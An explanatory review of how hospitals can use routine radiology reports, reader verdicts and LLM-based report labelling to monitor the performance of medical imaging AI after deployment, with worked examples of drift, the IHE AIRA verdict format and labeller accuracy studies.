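# Using routine radiology reports to monitor medical imaging AI after deployment

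## Why check imaging AI after it is installed, and why use the radiology report?

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and other medical images and returns a finding, a measurement or a piece of text. A regulator reviews most products before hospitals may use them on patients. In post-deployment monitoring, the hospital then checks whether the software works on its own scanners and patients, and whether it keeps working. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for radiologists, compares this monitoring to the MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for British cars.

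To check the software, a hospital needs something to compare its results with, and the radiology report could serve that purpose. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, already reads nearly every scan and writes a report of what it shows. In principle, the hospital can compare each report with the software's result without paying anyone to read the images again.

### One head CT, from order to report

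*Imaging AI in Practice* (Wiggins, Magudia and Schmidt, 2021) followed a head CT through a simulated hospital that 16 vendors had connected for the Radiological Society of North America. In the scenario, a doctor ordered the scan for a patient who reached the emergency department with signs of a stroke.

The doctor enters the order in the electronic health record, the hospital's main patient file. The order then goes to the radiology information system (RIS), which schedules and tracks the department's work and lets staff refine which images to take. The RIS passes the order to the scanner. The scanner sends its images to an image server, which in most hospitals is part of the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where radiologists call up scans.

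The image server sends a copy of the scan to an AI orchestrator, a program that chooses the right algorithm for each scan. The orchestrator removes the patient's identity if necessary, sends the images to the algorithm, attaches the result to the right examination and returns it to the server. This result, the AI output, might be the words "haemorrhage suspected", a score, or an outline around a bleed. A radiologist then opens the scan in a viewer, with the AI output alongside, dictates the findings into a reporting system and signs the text. The signed text is the final report, which goes back to the health record for the emergency doctor to read.

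The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft from 2026, calls for the AI analysis to be complete before anyone starts to interpret the images. In this workflow, the end of the scan triggers the software, and a completion message from the software moves the scan onto the radiologist's worklist. In practice, AI results may be missing when the radiologist starts reading, for reasons that Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026) discuss. Radiologists may therefore write some reports with the AI output on screen and others without it, and the wording of a report may not show which. In either case, under the college's draft, the radiologist still issues the report and is legally responsible for it.

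### What the software returns

Some imaging AI only flags urgent scans. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department whose radiologists used to read scans in order of arrival. After the department installed a haemorrhage detector in 2018, every relevant CT went to the software automatically, and radiologists used alerts at the workstation to see which scans to open first. This kind of output is easy to compare with a radiology report because both indicate whether there is a bleed.

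Other products mark images or take measurements. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a set-up in which the software draws overlays on the images, the radiologist checks them in the PACS, and a dictation macro (a shortcut that inserts prepared text) puts the measured values into the report. This is convenient for the radiologist, but it makes the report harder to use for monitoring. If the number in the report came from the software, agreement between the two is very weak evidence that the measurement is correct.

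The newest group uses large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to draft the report itself. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a radiologist to verify every draft for accuracy and context. The final report therefore starts as AI output, so the radiologist's changes are the informative thing to record.

### Four numbers from one table

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) gives counts for three haemorrhage detectors that ran in a city's routine practice for more than 15 months. One of them processed 1,071 head CTs:

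| | Haemorrhage present | Haemorrhage absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flagged the scan** | 264 | 60 | 324 |
| **AI did not flag it** | 19 | 728 | 747 |
| **Total** | 283 | 788 | 1,071 |

The columns come from the reference standard, meaning the best available statement of whether the disease was there. Four measures follow.

- Sensitivity is the share of real haemorrhages that the software flagged: 264 / 283, or 93.3%.
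- Specificity is the share of haemorrhage-free scans that it left alone: 728 / 788, or 92.4%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that really had a haemorrhage: 264 / 324, or 81.5%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that really had none: 728 / 747, or 97.5%.

Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, so they need not change when haemorrhage becomes more or less common. The predictive values do change, because they combine the columns. In the table, 26% of scans showed a haemorrhage. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, found one in only 10.5% of 2,960 head CTs at the University Hospital of Würzburg. If the detector from the table processed 1,000 scans with that mix at the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 98 of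 the 105 haemorrhages and 68 of the 895 other scans. Its positive predictive value would drop to 59%, so about two in five alerts would be false, compared with fewer than one in five in the table.

### Why a good result may not hold

AI for detecting intracranial haemorrhage can perform worse at an individual hospital than published figures suggest. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. The review *Deep learning in neurosurgery* describes a study by Voter and colleagues, who ran a detector approved by the US Food and Drug Administration on 3,605 adult head CTs. Sensitivity and positive predictive value were lower than earlier studies had led them to expect, and accuracy was lower still in patients who had previously had brain surgery.

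Such a mismatch can exist on the day of installation or develop later through what is usually called drift, a change over time in the patients, scanners, disease or software that alters how well the AI performs. For instance, a hospital that opens a neurosurgery ward starts sending its detector more scans from the kind of patients on whom Voter and colleagues found it performed poorly.

The best-documented case of equipment and time together affecting an AI's results comes from breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes connecting Google's mammography software to two London screening services, where it ran without influencing anyone's care. The software scores each case and would recall women with scores above a threshold for further tests. The team had set the thresholds using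 historical data, mostly from 2016. When the software went live in late 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team raised the thresholds, the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The scores still separated cancers from normal mammograms about as well as before, but the right threshold for calling a score suspicious had changed. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to several changes over the intervening years, including newer machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who recalled fewer women. The machines are a plausible cause. In the team's older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

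Differences between manufacturers can be larger. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one commercial product to 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites. With the same threshold for all machines, the software flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. Its sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens images and 65.7% on the Philips images. The Philips figure is rough because it is based on only 35 cancers. But radiologists reading the same Philips images had a sensitivity of 94.3%, so poor image quality is unlikely to explain the software's lower sensitivity. A separate threshold for the Philips machines raised the software's sensitivity to 77.1%, still well below the radiologists'. One of the six sites replaced its machine during the study, and a replacement from a different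 manufacturer could change the software's performance at a hospital by this much.

Changes in protocol, meaning the settings and naming rules for a scan, are harder to spot because they involve no purchase. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* (2025) describes a commercial tool for detecting aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Its results varied with the radiation dose and the method used to reconstruct the images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own. Staff changed the description of one type of MRI series, and the routing rules no longer recognised it. As a result, the weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve tracts fell to zero.

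The same hospital bought photon-counting CT scanners, a new type that often produces larger images and thinner slices. A program that outlines the arteries of the head and neck failed repeatedly on their scans. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which increased the median time from 19 minutes to 44. In both Mayo cases the AI produced no output, so comparing outputs with reports would not have revealed either problem. A weekly count of runs caught the first one, and any monitoring scheme needs such a count in addition to comparisons.

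### A second opinion the hospital has already paid for

Kelly and colleagues noticed their problem after about two weeks by comparing how often the software would recall a woman with how often the human reader did. They could not yet know which women would turn out to have cancer, since that takes years of follow-up. Their comparison is a crude version of the central idea, which is that radiologists' routine work already provides a second opinion on every scan within days.

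Benjamin, Engelhard and colleagues (2020), in *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML*, gave an early full account of using radiology reports to monitor imaging AI. Until then, developers had mostly relied on retrospective expert review to establish what a scan showed, with specialists re-reading and labeling selected scans. Benjamin and colleagues objected that experts can sustain this only in short bursts, and that labeling old scans doesn't show how the software is performing now.

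Their paper distinguishes feedback from monitoring. Feedback is information about an algorithm's performance, made up of the AI output and the truth to compare it with. A team can gather feedback once, before or after approval, and use it to train or test the next version. For example, a developer might assemble 500 head CTs with expert readings. Monitoring means gathering feedback continuously while the software is in use, to determine whether it performs as expected. A hospital could do this by comparing each day's haemorrhage alerts with that day's reports, and warning its staff and the developer when the two start to diverge.

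The definition of feedback requires the truth, but the paper's example of an algorithm working "as expected" in monitoring is one that behaves consistently with the radiologist. That standard is weaker and much easier to apply. Benjamin and colleagues recognized that the report is an imperfect substitute for the truth, because it does not contain the final diagnosis and one radiologist's reading is weaker evidence than the consensus of several. They expected the large number of cases to make up for this. More cases do help with random errors, but not with a mistake that most radiologists make in the same way.

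In the proposed design, radiologists would insert spoken hyperlinks from sentences in the report to places on the image. Language software would extract labels from the text, and a central cloud system would pool images and labels from many hospitals, so that a problem at one hospital could serve as a warning to the others. The paper describes this system but reports no trial of it.

All five authors worked for Philips or its subsidiary Philips Algotec, and Philips sells systems for viewing and reporting scans. They favoured a single product that combines viewing with reporting, and they wanted the PACS supplier, rather than a neutral third party such as a professional society, to host and use the pooled data. Both recommendations suit Philips's business, so they deserve less weight. The method itself doesn't depend on them, because a hospital can compare AI outputs with reports whoever made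 the software. The Royal College of Radiologists, which has no such product to sell, also accepts the radiologist's report as a possible reference for audits, though it prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome.

Radiology reports can be used to check the AI only while radiologists keep reading the images. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would sign off normal X-rays by itself, and points out that audits of its disagreements with radiologists would then stop. The paper proposes sending radiologists a random sample of the X-rays the software classified as normal, which brings back some of the work the automation was meant to save.

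Where radiologists do read every scan, this kind of monitoring needs the radiologist's judgement, a way to match it to the AI output, and a reason to trust that judgement. The judgement is dictated as prose, so it has to be converted into a form that a computer can count. The AI output and the report come from different systems, so somebody has to join the two for each examination, usually through the accession number that identifies the imaging order.

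Trustworthiness is the hardest requirement for the reports to meet. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared a commercial detector with the original reports on 4,946 head CTs from 18 hospitals, and a neuroradiologist reviewed the cases where they differed. The software had missed 12.4% of the haemorrhages, and the reports had missed 10.9%.

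## How can a radiologist's judgement of the AI be recorded during normal reading?

A final report describes the patient and does not have to mention the software. A hospital can infer what the radiologist thought of an AI output by comparing the output with the report afterwards, or it can collect a reader verdict, which is an explicit acceptance, correction or rejection that the radiologist records while reading the scan. Developers have built or proposed several ways to capture this judgement, including voice commands during dictation and logs of the radiologist's edits to an AI draft.

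### Linking a sentence to a place on the image

Benjamin and colleagues proposed spoken hyperlinks, which take very little effort. A radiologist who finds an aneurysm measures it on the image, dictates a sentence about it and says "Hyperlink". The reporting system then links the sentence to the location and the measurement, so the label that the hospital extracts from the sentence also has a position, usually marked by a pointer or a rough box.

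The position matters when a scan shows more than one finding. If the AI marks a nodule in the right lung and the radiologist describes one in the left, a comparison that only searches for the word "nodule" would count this as agreement. A link would reveal the mismatch.

Here, software later compares the radiologist's links with the AI's output. The radiologist doesn't judge the AI and may not even have seen its output. This keeps the radiologist's work light, but missing links are hard to interpret. Benjamin and colleagues pointed out that an unlinked area may be normal, or may contain something the radiologist didn't think worth linking. Radiologists also link to normal anatomy, for instance to answer a question from the referring doctor, and they may favour findings that are important or easy to overlook.

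Radiologists may also link only representative lesions. If a patient has twelve liver tumours and the radiologist links two, software that correctly marks all twelve will seem to have raised ten false alarms, unless the monitoring team knows not to treat unlinked tumours as absent. Benjamin and colleagues suggested that training radiologists or refining the interface might help. Without a trial, it is unclear how often busy radiologists would use the command.

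### Buttons for accepting and rejecting

A more direct method lets the radiologist correct the AI's marks. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes an early design from Ohio State University for software that looks for brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere. The software marks the centre of each suspected tumour on an MRI scan. A button in the PACS opens a second viewer, where the neuroradiologist can delete false marks, edit others and add tumours the software missed. The viewer saves the corrected marks in a separate store. From time to time, a training server collects these marks and the images and produces a new version of the software.

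The team simulated this loop with growing amounts of annotated data. At a setting that found 90% of the metastases, the software made 14.2 false marks per patient with 93 annotated exams, 9.78 with 155 and 9.12 with 217. Most of the improvement came from the first 62 extra exams. The team trained and tested within each dataset in turn, so the test patients also changed, and some of the difference may be due to them.

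The simulation supports the idea that corrections can improve software, but it does not show how many corrections radiologists would make on a working day. The design also let radiologists choose whether to review the AI marks. Benjamin and colleagues criticised the design for relying on a custom-built tool outside the routine workflow. That is a little harsh, because the viewer opens with one click from the PACS, but the radiologist still has to work in another window. Cook and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic viewer with similar choices (accept, rework or reject).

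### A common format for verdicts

If each supplier stores these clicks differently, a hospital with ten AI products may need ten ways to count them. *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), is a draft specification for storing them in the same form. IHE writes specifications that let hospital systems from different suppliers exchange data.

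The profile, IHE's term for such a specification, divides the work among four "actors", or software roles. The Quality Note Creator records the verdicts. The Image Manager/Image Archive, typically the PACS, stores them with the scan. The Image Display shows doctors the scan and the AI results, and the Quality Information Reporter retrieves verdicts for statistics. One product can fill several roles, so a viewer might also record verdicts.

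Each AI result receives one of six outcomes. The examples in this table imagine software that looks for lung nodules on chest CT.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | The assessor considers the result correct | The marked nodule is real |
| **Modified** | The assessor has corrected the result | The nodule is real, but the AI measured it wrongly |
| **Rejected** | The assessor considers the result incorrect | The "nodule" is a blood vessel |
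| **Added** | The assessor has added something the AI missed | The radiologist marks another nodule |
| **Unable to assess** | The assessor looked and still can't tell | Breathing has blurred that part of the scan |
| **Unassessed** | Nobody has assessed the result | The radiologist never looked at the mark |

Suppose the AI marks three nodules. The radiologist accepts one, corrects the size of another, rejects the third and adds a fourth that the AI missed. The Quality Note Creator then writes a new set of results containing the three nodules the radiologist accepted, corrected or added. It also writes an Assessment Status Object, a structured file that lists all four judgements, who made them and when.

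Finally, it sends the archive a rejection note for the AI's original results. The archive keeps these results but does not return them for ordinary requests, which protects the patient from a false finding. A doctor on the ward who opens the scan sees three nodules. The quality team's software connects through a specially configured address, so the team can still retrieve the original results, see that the AI mistook a vessel for a nodule, and count the error.

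The Assessment Status Object also records whether the verdict came from one person's review, a review by several people, or an automatic comparison with one radiologist's report. A hospital can therefore store reader verdicts and report comparisons in the same format and still tell them apart.

How much detail the radiologist's judgement can include depends on the AI product. If the software returns its findings as a PDF or a flat image, the radiologist can only accept or reject them all together. Judging findings individually requires an identifier for each one, which some products don't supply.

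IHE deliberately left out criteria for judging the AI's results, so one radiologist may accept an outline that a colleague would redraw, and both verdicts comply with the profile. The profile also has no scale for the severity of an error. A false haemorrhage alarm that triggers an urgent response and a stray mark on a harmless calcification are both recorded as "rejected". IHE lists severity as an open question because developers, regulators and hospital quality teams might want it, but doctors reading scans would have little use for it. This is a serious gap for monitoring, since a hospital's rejection rate could hold steady while the errors became more dangerous.

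The prevalence of correct results, one of the statistics IHE suggests, can mislead because it leaves out rejected findings. It is defined as accepted findings divided by accepted plus modified findings. If radiologists accept 90 findings, modify none and reject 10, the result is 100%, and it would still be 100% if they rejected 50. The matching statistic for incorrect results counts rejections but uses the same denominator, so it can exceed 100%, and it reaches 150% in the nodule example. Positive predictive value is a safer choice, and a hospital can calculate it from the same verdicts. It would be 90% with 10 rejections and 64% with 50.

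The profile is still in trial implementation, the stage at which suppliers test a specification before IHE makes it final. IHE's radiology committee kept it at that stage in February 2026, with the comment "Too New".

### Templates that the AI fills in

Radiologists may be more willing to give verdicts if doing so also writes the report. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built for chest X-rays at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. A commercial product analyses the image and returns its findings about five minutes after the examination. The reporting system copies them into a structured template with set fields for each abnormality.

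The radiologist might open the form and find a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) already entered, with its location given as lower left and its probability as medium. The radiologist can change any of these entries and add the effusion's size. Clicking "add to final report" confirms the finding, and clicking "reject AI finding" removes it. The radiologist can also enter abnormalities that the AI missed.

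To test the system, three trainee radiologists each reported 20 chest X-rays in free text, 20 in an ordinary structured form and 20 in the prefilled form. Reports took 66.8 seconds on average with the prefilled form and about 86 seconds with either of the other methods. Since the trainees saw the AI's marks in every case, the saving probably came from not having to re-enter its findings. Two senior radiologists judged the prefilled reports to be as correct as the ordinary structured ones. The test was small and took place at a single hospital.

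For monitoring, the system's weak point is storage. It deletes the AI's original results file as soon as it has converted it, and the database keeps the content of the final structured report. A hospital that wants to count false alarms would have to save the original output as well, because an effusion that the AI reported and the radiologist rejected could otherwise be missing from the record. Structured reports can also lose nuance. Jorg and colleagues note that they leave little room for vague wording and that radiologists tend to avoid them for chest X-rays, where findings are often unclear.

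Some systems fill in the report but collect radiologists' opinions of the AI elsewhere. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes an online form where radiologists could comment on an algorithm's performance. Such a form is a good way to learn about faults, but it is difficult to calculate an error rate from complaints because nobody knows how many results the other radiologists checked and found correct.

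### Edits to an AI draft

When the AI drafts the whole report, every edit by the radiologist is a potential correction. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI drafting in routine care at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, between November 2023 and April 2024. Their model drafted reports on X-rays of any part of the body, in a median of three seconds. To use a draft, the radiologist selected a template in the usual reporting software, edited the text and signed it. A database logged the draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken.

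The team compared 11,980 X-rays reported using the model's drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the model. Average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Reviewers rated 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with a draft and 16 of the earlier ones. The study was not randomised and included at most about two dozen radiologists, so the time saving may not carry over to other hospitals.

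Huang and colleagues measured the editing with the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, added or deleted, divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. These figures don't show how much of the draft was medically wrong, because the rate counts every changed word equally. For example, a draft might say "There is no pneumothorax", meaning that no air has leaked into the space around the lung. Deleting "no" reverses the diagnosis but gives an error rate of 0.25, while rewording the sentence as "Pneumothorax absent" keeps the diagnosis the same and gives an error rate of 1.

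Comparing findings avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues also used RadGraph, a program that extracts findings and the relations between them from chest X-ray reports, to compare drafts with final versions. In a separate test, software searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, without showing its alerts to clinicians. It flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and the final reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56. Looking back through all the final reports, the researchers found 33 cases that met their criteria and had led to a call to the clinical team. The software had flagged 24 of them. The wording of the drafts affected these counts only where it changed the finding.

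The log cannot contain the report the radiologist would have written without a draft. An unedited sentence may mean that the radiologist checked it against the image and agreed, or just skimmed it. Skimming is a real concern because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not compare an edited draft with an independent report of the same X-ray, and suggest that having two radiologists read each image could help.

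### The cost of a click, and the meaning of a missing one

In these two studies, prefilled forms and drafts captured the radiologist's corrections and saved 19 to 29 seconds per report. A separate "agree" button would take extra time. If each verdict took five seconds, a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day would spend more than eight minutes a day on it.

Radiologists seem to want to give feedback on AI outputs. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about chest X-rays, they called feedback a "must-have", especially for recurring false alarms such as nipple shadows or the leads of a heart monitor. They wanted to mark outputs as right or wrong without leaving their normal workflow. The AI experts in the same study stressed the depth and quality of the feedback. It is hard to satisfy both groups because detailed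 feedback takes more time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital trial of a language-model assistant outside radiology, in which each additional step lowered the response rate.

When feedback buttons are voluntary, radiologists can leave nearly all examinations without a response. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, followed a breast-screening product across 112 medical facilities in Moscow. The workstation let radiologists agree or disagree with the AI. The software processed 593,261 examinations, and 33 radiologists gave 8,406 responses, about one for every 71 examinations. They agreed with the AI in 79.2% of the responses.

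Vasilev and colleagues call this level of agreement promising, but it is weak evidence about the other 98.6% of examinations. The true agreement rate would be 99.7% if the radiologists silently agreed with the AI on all of those, and 1.1% if they silently disagreed on all of them. Neither extreme is believable, but the responses alone can't establish where the true rate falls between them.

A missing rating may hide either approval or disagreement. In the language-model trial, clinicians explained bad answers in detail and said nothing about adequate ones, so a missing rating often meant mild approval. If radiologists behave the same way, the Moscow figure is too low. But radiologists may also have a reason not to record disagreement. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, and 32.3% were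 worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Some of them might prefer to write their own report without pressing the button. A rating may also be missing because the radiologist never opened the AI output and so has no opinion of it.

Even complete verdicts depend on which radiologist gives them. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists used a tool that suggested text as they wrote. Two accepted 68% and 66% of its suggestions, and the third accepted 41%. A hospital's acceptance rate could therefore fall because the staff rota changed, even if the software worked as before.

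For performance monitoring, the IHE profile requires the assessor to document every incorrect result, and then treats any other finding as accepted. This works if somebody has checked every result, but it looks risky in a busy reading room, where every skipped verdict would count as agreement with the AI. The profile's "unassessed" status is more accurate for a result that nobody marked. A hospital could also log whether the radiologist opened the AI output, and require a verdict on a small random sample of scans, including those where the AI found nothing. The sample would take a few minutes a day and would give an acceptance rate with a known denominator.

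Buttons for accepting or rejecting the AI's marks are a particular problem on scans where the AI found nothing, because there may be no mark to judge. The final report might show the radiologist's judgement instead, but reports also leave things out. *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)* (Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024), the proposal that led to the IHE profile, gives the example of an AI that finds no pneumothorax and a report that does not mention one. The radiologist may have looked and seen nothing worth reporting, or may have missed a pneumothorax that the AI also missed.

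## How is a free-text report turned into a label, and how often is the label wrong?

A hospital needs a labeller to compare thousands of reports with AI outputs. This is a program that uses the text of each report to label one finding as present, absent or uncertain. Most new labellers use an LLM. A label can be wrong even when the report is right, and the hospital may then mistake a correct output from the imaging AI for an error.

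### One report, several possible labels

Suppose a hospital wants to check its haemorrhage detector against this invented head CT report:

> **Clinical information:** Fall. Subdural haematoma in 2023, drained.
>
> **Findings:** Large left scalp haematoma. Small right subdural haemorrhage, unchanged since yesterday. Faint density in the left frontal lobe, cannot exclude new haemorrhage.
>
> **Impression:** No significant change since yesterday.

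A subdural haemorrhage or haematoma is a bleed between the brain and the skull.

The hospital first chooses the finding to label, which should match what the AI is meant to detect. Here the finding is bleeding inside the skull, so the scalp haematoma doesn't count.

Next, the hospital defines "present". The bleed from 2023 doesn't count because surgeons drained it. The right subdural haemorrhage is harder to classify because it isn't new, but it is still visible and the detector should flag it. If the hospital counted only new bleeding, a correct alert could look like a false alarm.

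It is hard to think of all these cases in advance. Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports*, found them by having two people independently label ten findings in each of 200 German reports. The two disagreed on 80 of the 2,000 labels, 26 times because the instructions were unclear and 54 times because of carelessness. The team then added rules for the unclear cases, such as ignoring past findings that are no longer present.

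The hospital also has to choose which part of the report to use. The impression, the summary at the end, is short and usually contains the main conclusion. In the invented report, though, it says only that nothing has changed. Using the findings as well solves this problem, but the two sections can contradict each other, in which case Wihl and colleagues followed the impression.

The hospital then writes a prompt, the instructions that the LLM receives with each report. The hospital might ask whether the report describes bleeding inside the skull that is visible on this scan, and tell the LLM to ignore scalp haematomas and bleeding that has resolved. Detailed rules seem to help. When Wihl and colleagues added such rules to the prompt, the share of GPT-4o's positive labels that were right rose from 83% to 95% in 100 consecutive reports. Without the rules, GPT-4o labelled a subdural haematoma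 as present when the report mentioned only past surgery for one. At a setting that minimises random variation in its answers, the improvement was smaller (86% to 93%) and could have been due to chance.

The LLM usually returns its answer in JSON, a text format that software can process. A program checks that the answer is one of the permitted values and resubmits the report if it isn't. Some reports may never get a label. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026), a cloud provider's content filter blocked 12 of 24,446 chest CT reports. A hospital should count such failures separately, since recording them as "absent" would create false negatives.

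There is no agreed way to label a report that says a finding "cannot be excluded". Yamagishi and colleagues counted possible findings as present. Wihl and colleagues counted "probable" as present and "unlikely" as absent, and removed findings that leaned neither way. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, studied AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They left out 1,685 scans with an indeterminate report and 8,127 that the radiologist had described as suboptimal, together 24% of the scans done to look for a clot. Such scans are probably harder for the AI too, so leaving them out may make it look more accurate than it is.

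For monitoring, it seems safer to keep "uncertain" as a separate label and calculate the AI's results both with and without those cases. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues used a template with a separate "uncertain" label for X-rays of the clavicle, elbow and thumb in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*. *GreenRFM* (2026) describes a scheme with a single code for uncertain and missing labels, which is less useful here because a hedged report and a failed extraction need different follow-up.

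LLMs are also worse at recognising doubt than clear statements. When Wihl and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade findings on a five-point scale of certainty, it graded 91% of the definite findings correctly but only 7 of the 20 uncertain ones. Uncertain observations were also the hardest for the software to learn in *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026), which labels reports automatically when its confidence is high enough and sends the rest to experts. This approach would suit a hospital too.

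A report that says "unchanged" is hard to label if it doesn't say what is unchanged. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) describes a method that picks out sentences comparing the scan with an earlier one, then labels the disease as improved, unchanged or worse. If the impression says only "no change", the hospital also needs the label from the earlier report.

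The invented report can therefore produce different labels, depending on the rules:

| Text and rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Findings and impression, any visible bleeding inside the skull | Present |
| Findings and impression, new bleeding only | Uncertain |
| Findings and impression, new bleeding only, with possible findings counted as present | Present |
| Impression only | Uncertain |
| Any mention of "haematoma" | Present, because of the scalp and the 2023 bleed |

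The last step is to check a sample of the labels by hand, ideally before the hospital uses any of them to judge the AI.

### From keyword rules to language models

The simplest labellers searched reports for keywords and could mistake "possible pneumonia" for pneumonia. CheXpert, a rule-based labeller from 2019, gave uncertain findings their own label, as *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) describes. Other labellers learned from reports that people had labelled. LLMs can work from written instructions alone, which makes them much easier to adapt to a new finding. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (Santomartino and colleagues, 2024) compared four labellers on chest X-ray reports, including CheXpert and ChatGPT-4. The labellers' accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3%, and they performed poorly in patients over 80, according to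 AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*.

### How often LLM labels are wrong

*Evaluation of Llama2 and Llama3 for Automated Extraction of Ground Truth* (Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues at Emory University, 2024) tested two generations of open LLMs, which a hospital can run on its own computers. It compared the models' labels with human labels on 250 reports of CTs for pulmonary embolism and 250 head CT reports. The best model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity for embolism, and 93% sensitivity and 100% specificity for haemorrhage.

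The haemorrhage sensitivity is a rough estimate. The reports were a random sample, so if 8% of them described a haemorrhage, there would be only 20 cases, and one error would change the sensitivity by five percentage points. None of the models extracted details reliably. They were 25% to 61% accurate on how deep in the lung's arteries a clot lay, and 63% to 74% accurate on whether a haemorrhage was acute. A hospital could have used these labels to count the clots the AI missed, but not to tell whether most of them were small.

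*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger test, with 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals that a commercial haemorrhage detector had processed. Eight open LLMs and GPT-4o labelled the impression of each report using the same prompt. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the impressions and set aside 236 (14%) as too ambiguous or incomplete to label.

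On the remaining 1,490, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 81%. The largest Llama model had 85% and 72%, and the smallest did no better than guessing. These figures are far lower than Emory's, but the samples are very different. The radiologists had reviewed every case where the detector disagreed with the LLMs' combined vote, but only a few where they agreed. Their sample therefore had a larger share of difficult reports, and the error rate across all 29,766 was probably much lower.

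Some of the errors arose because the prompt asked about "intracranial" haemorrhage without mentioning the scalp, and the LLMs often labelled scalp haematomas as intracranial. Flanders and colleagues contrast this with a study of 37 radiology practices, in which the team had developed its GPT-4o prompt on real reports beforehand and found one missed haemorrhage in 200 reviewed cases.

Flanders and colleagues conclude that a vote among several LLMs is more reliable than a single LLM, but their evidence is weak. They compared the voting schemes by how well the labels agreed with the haemorrhage detector, and a labeller can agree more with the detector without being more faithful to the report. The vote of the eight open LLMs had a specificity of only 37% against the radiologists' reading, partly because four votes out of eight were enough for a positive label. However, this comparison is biased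 against the vote, because the team selected most of the sample from cases where this vote disagreed with the detector.

Yamagishi and colleagues provide better evidence for voting, though the gain was small. They used GPT-5.4 to label 18 abnormalities in chest CT reports, and radiologists labelled 100 of the reports by hand. The F1 score combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of true findings that the labeller catches. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 score of 95.1%, and a majority vote of three LLMs reached 96.0%.

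The same study shows that agreement between labels depends heavily on how a finding is defined. GPT-5.4 agreed with the dataset's existing labels 96.4% of the time overall, but only 79.4% for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). Some of the existing labels seemed to count any mention of small nodes as lymphadenopathy. Radiologists reviewed 99 of these disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91.

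Reports written from a template are easier to label. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 LLMs, a set of fixed rules and eight radiologists on 2,923 pulmonary embolism reports with 14 fields each. The best LLMs had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the radiologists and 0.81 for the rules. The weakest LLM scored 0.65, so describing a labeller only as "an LLM" is too vague.

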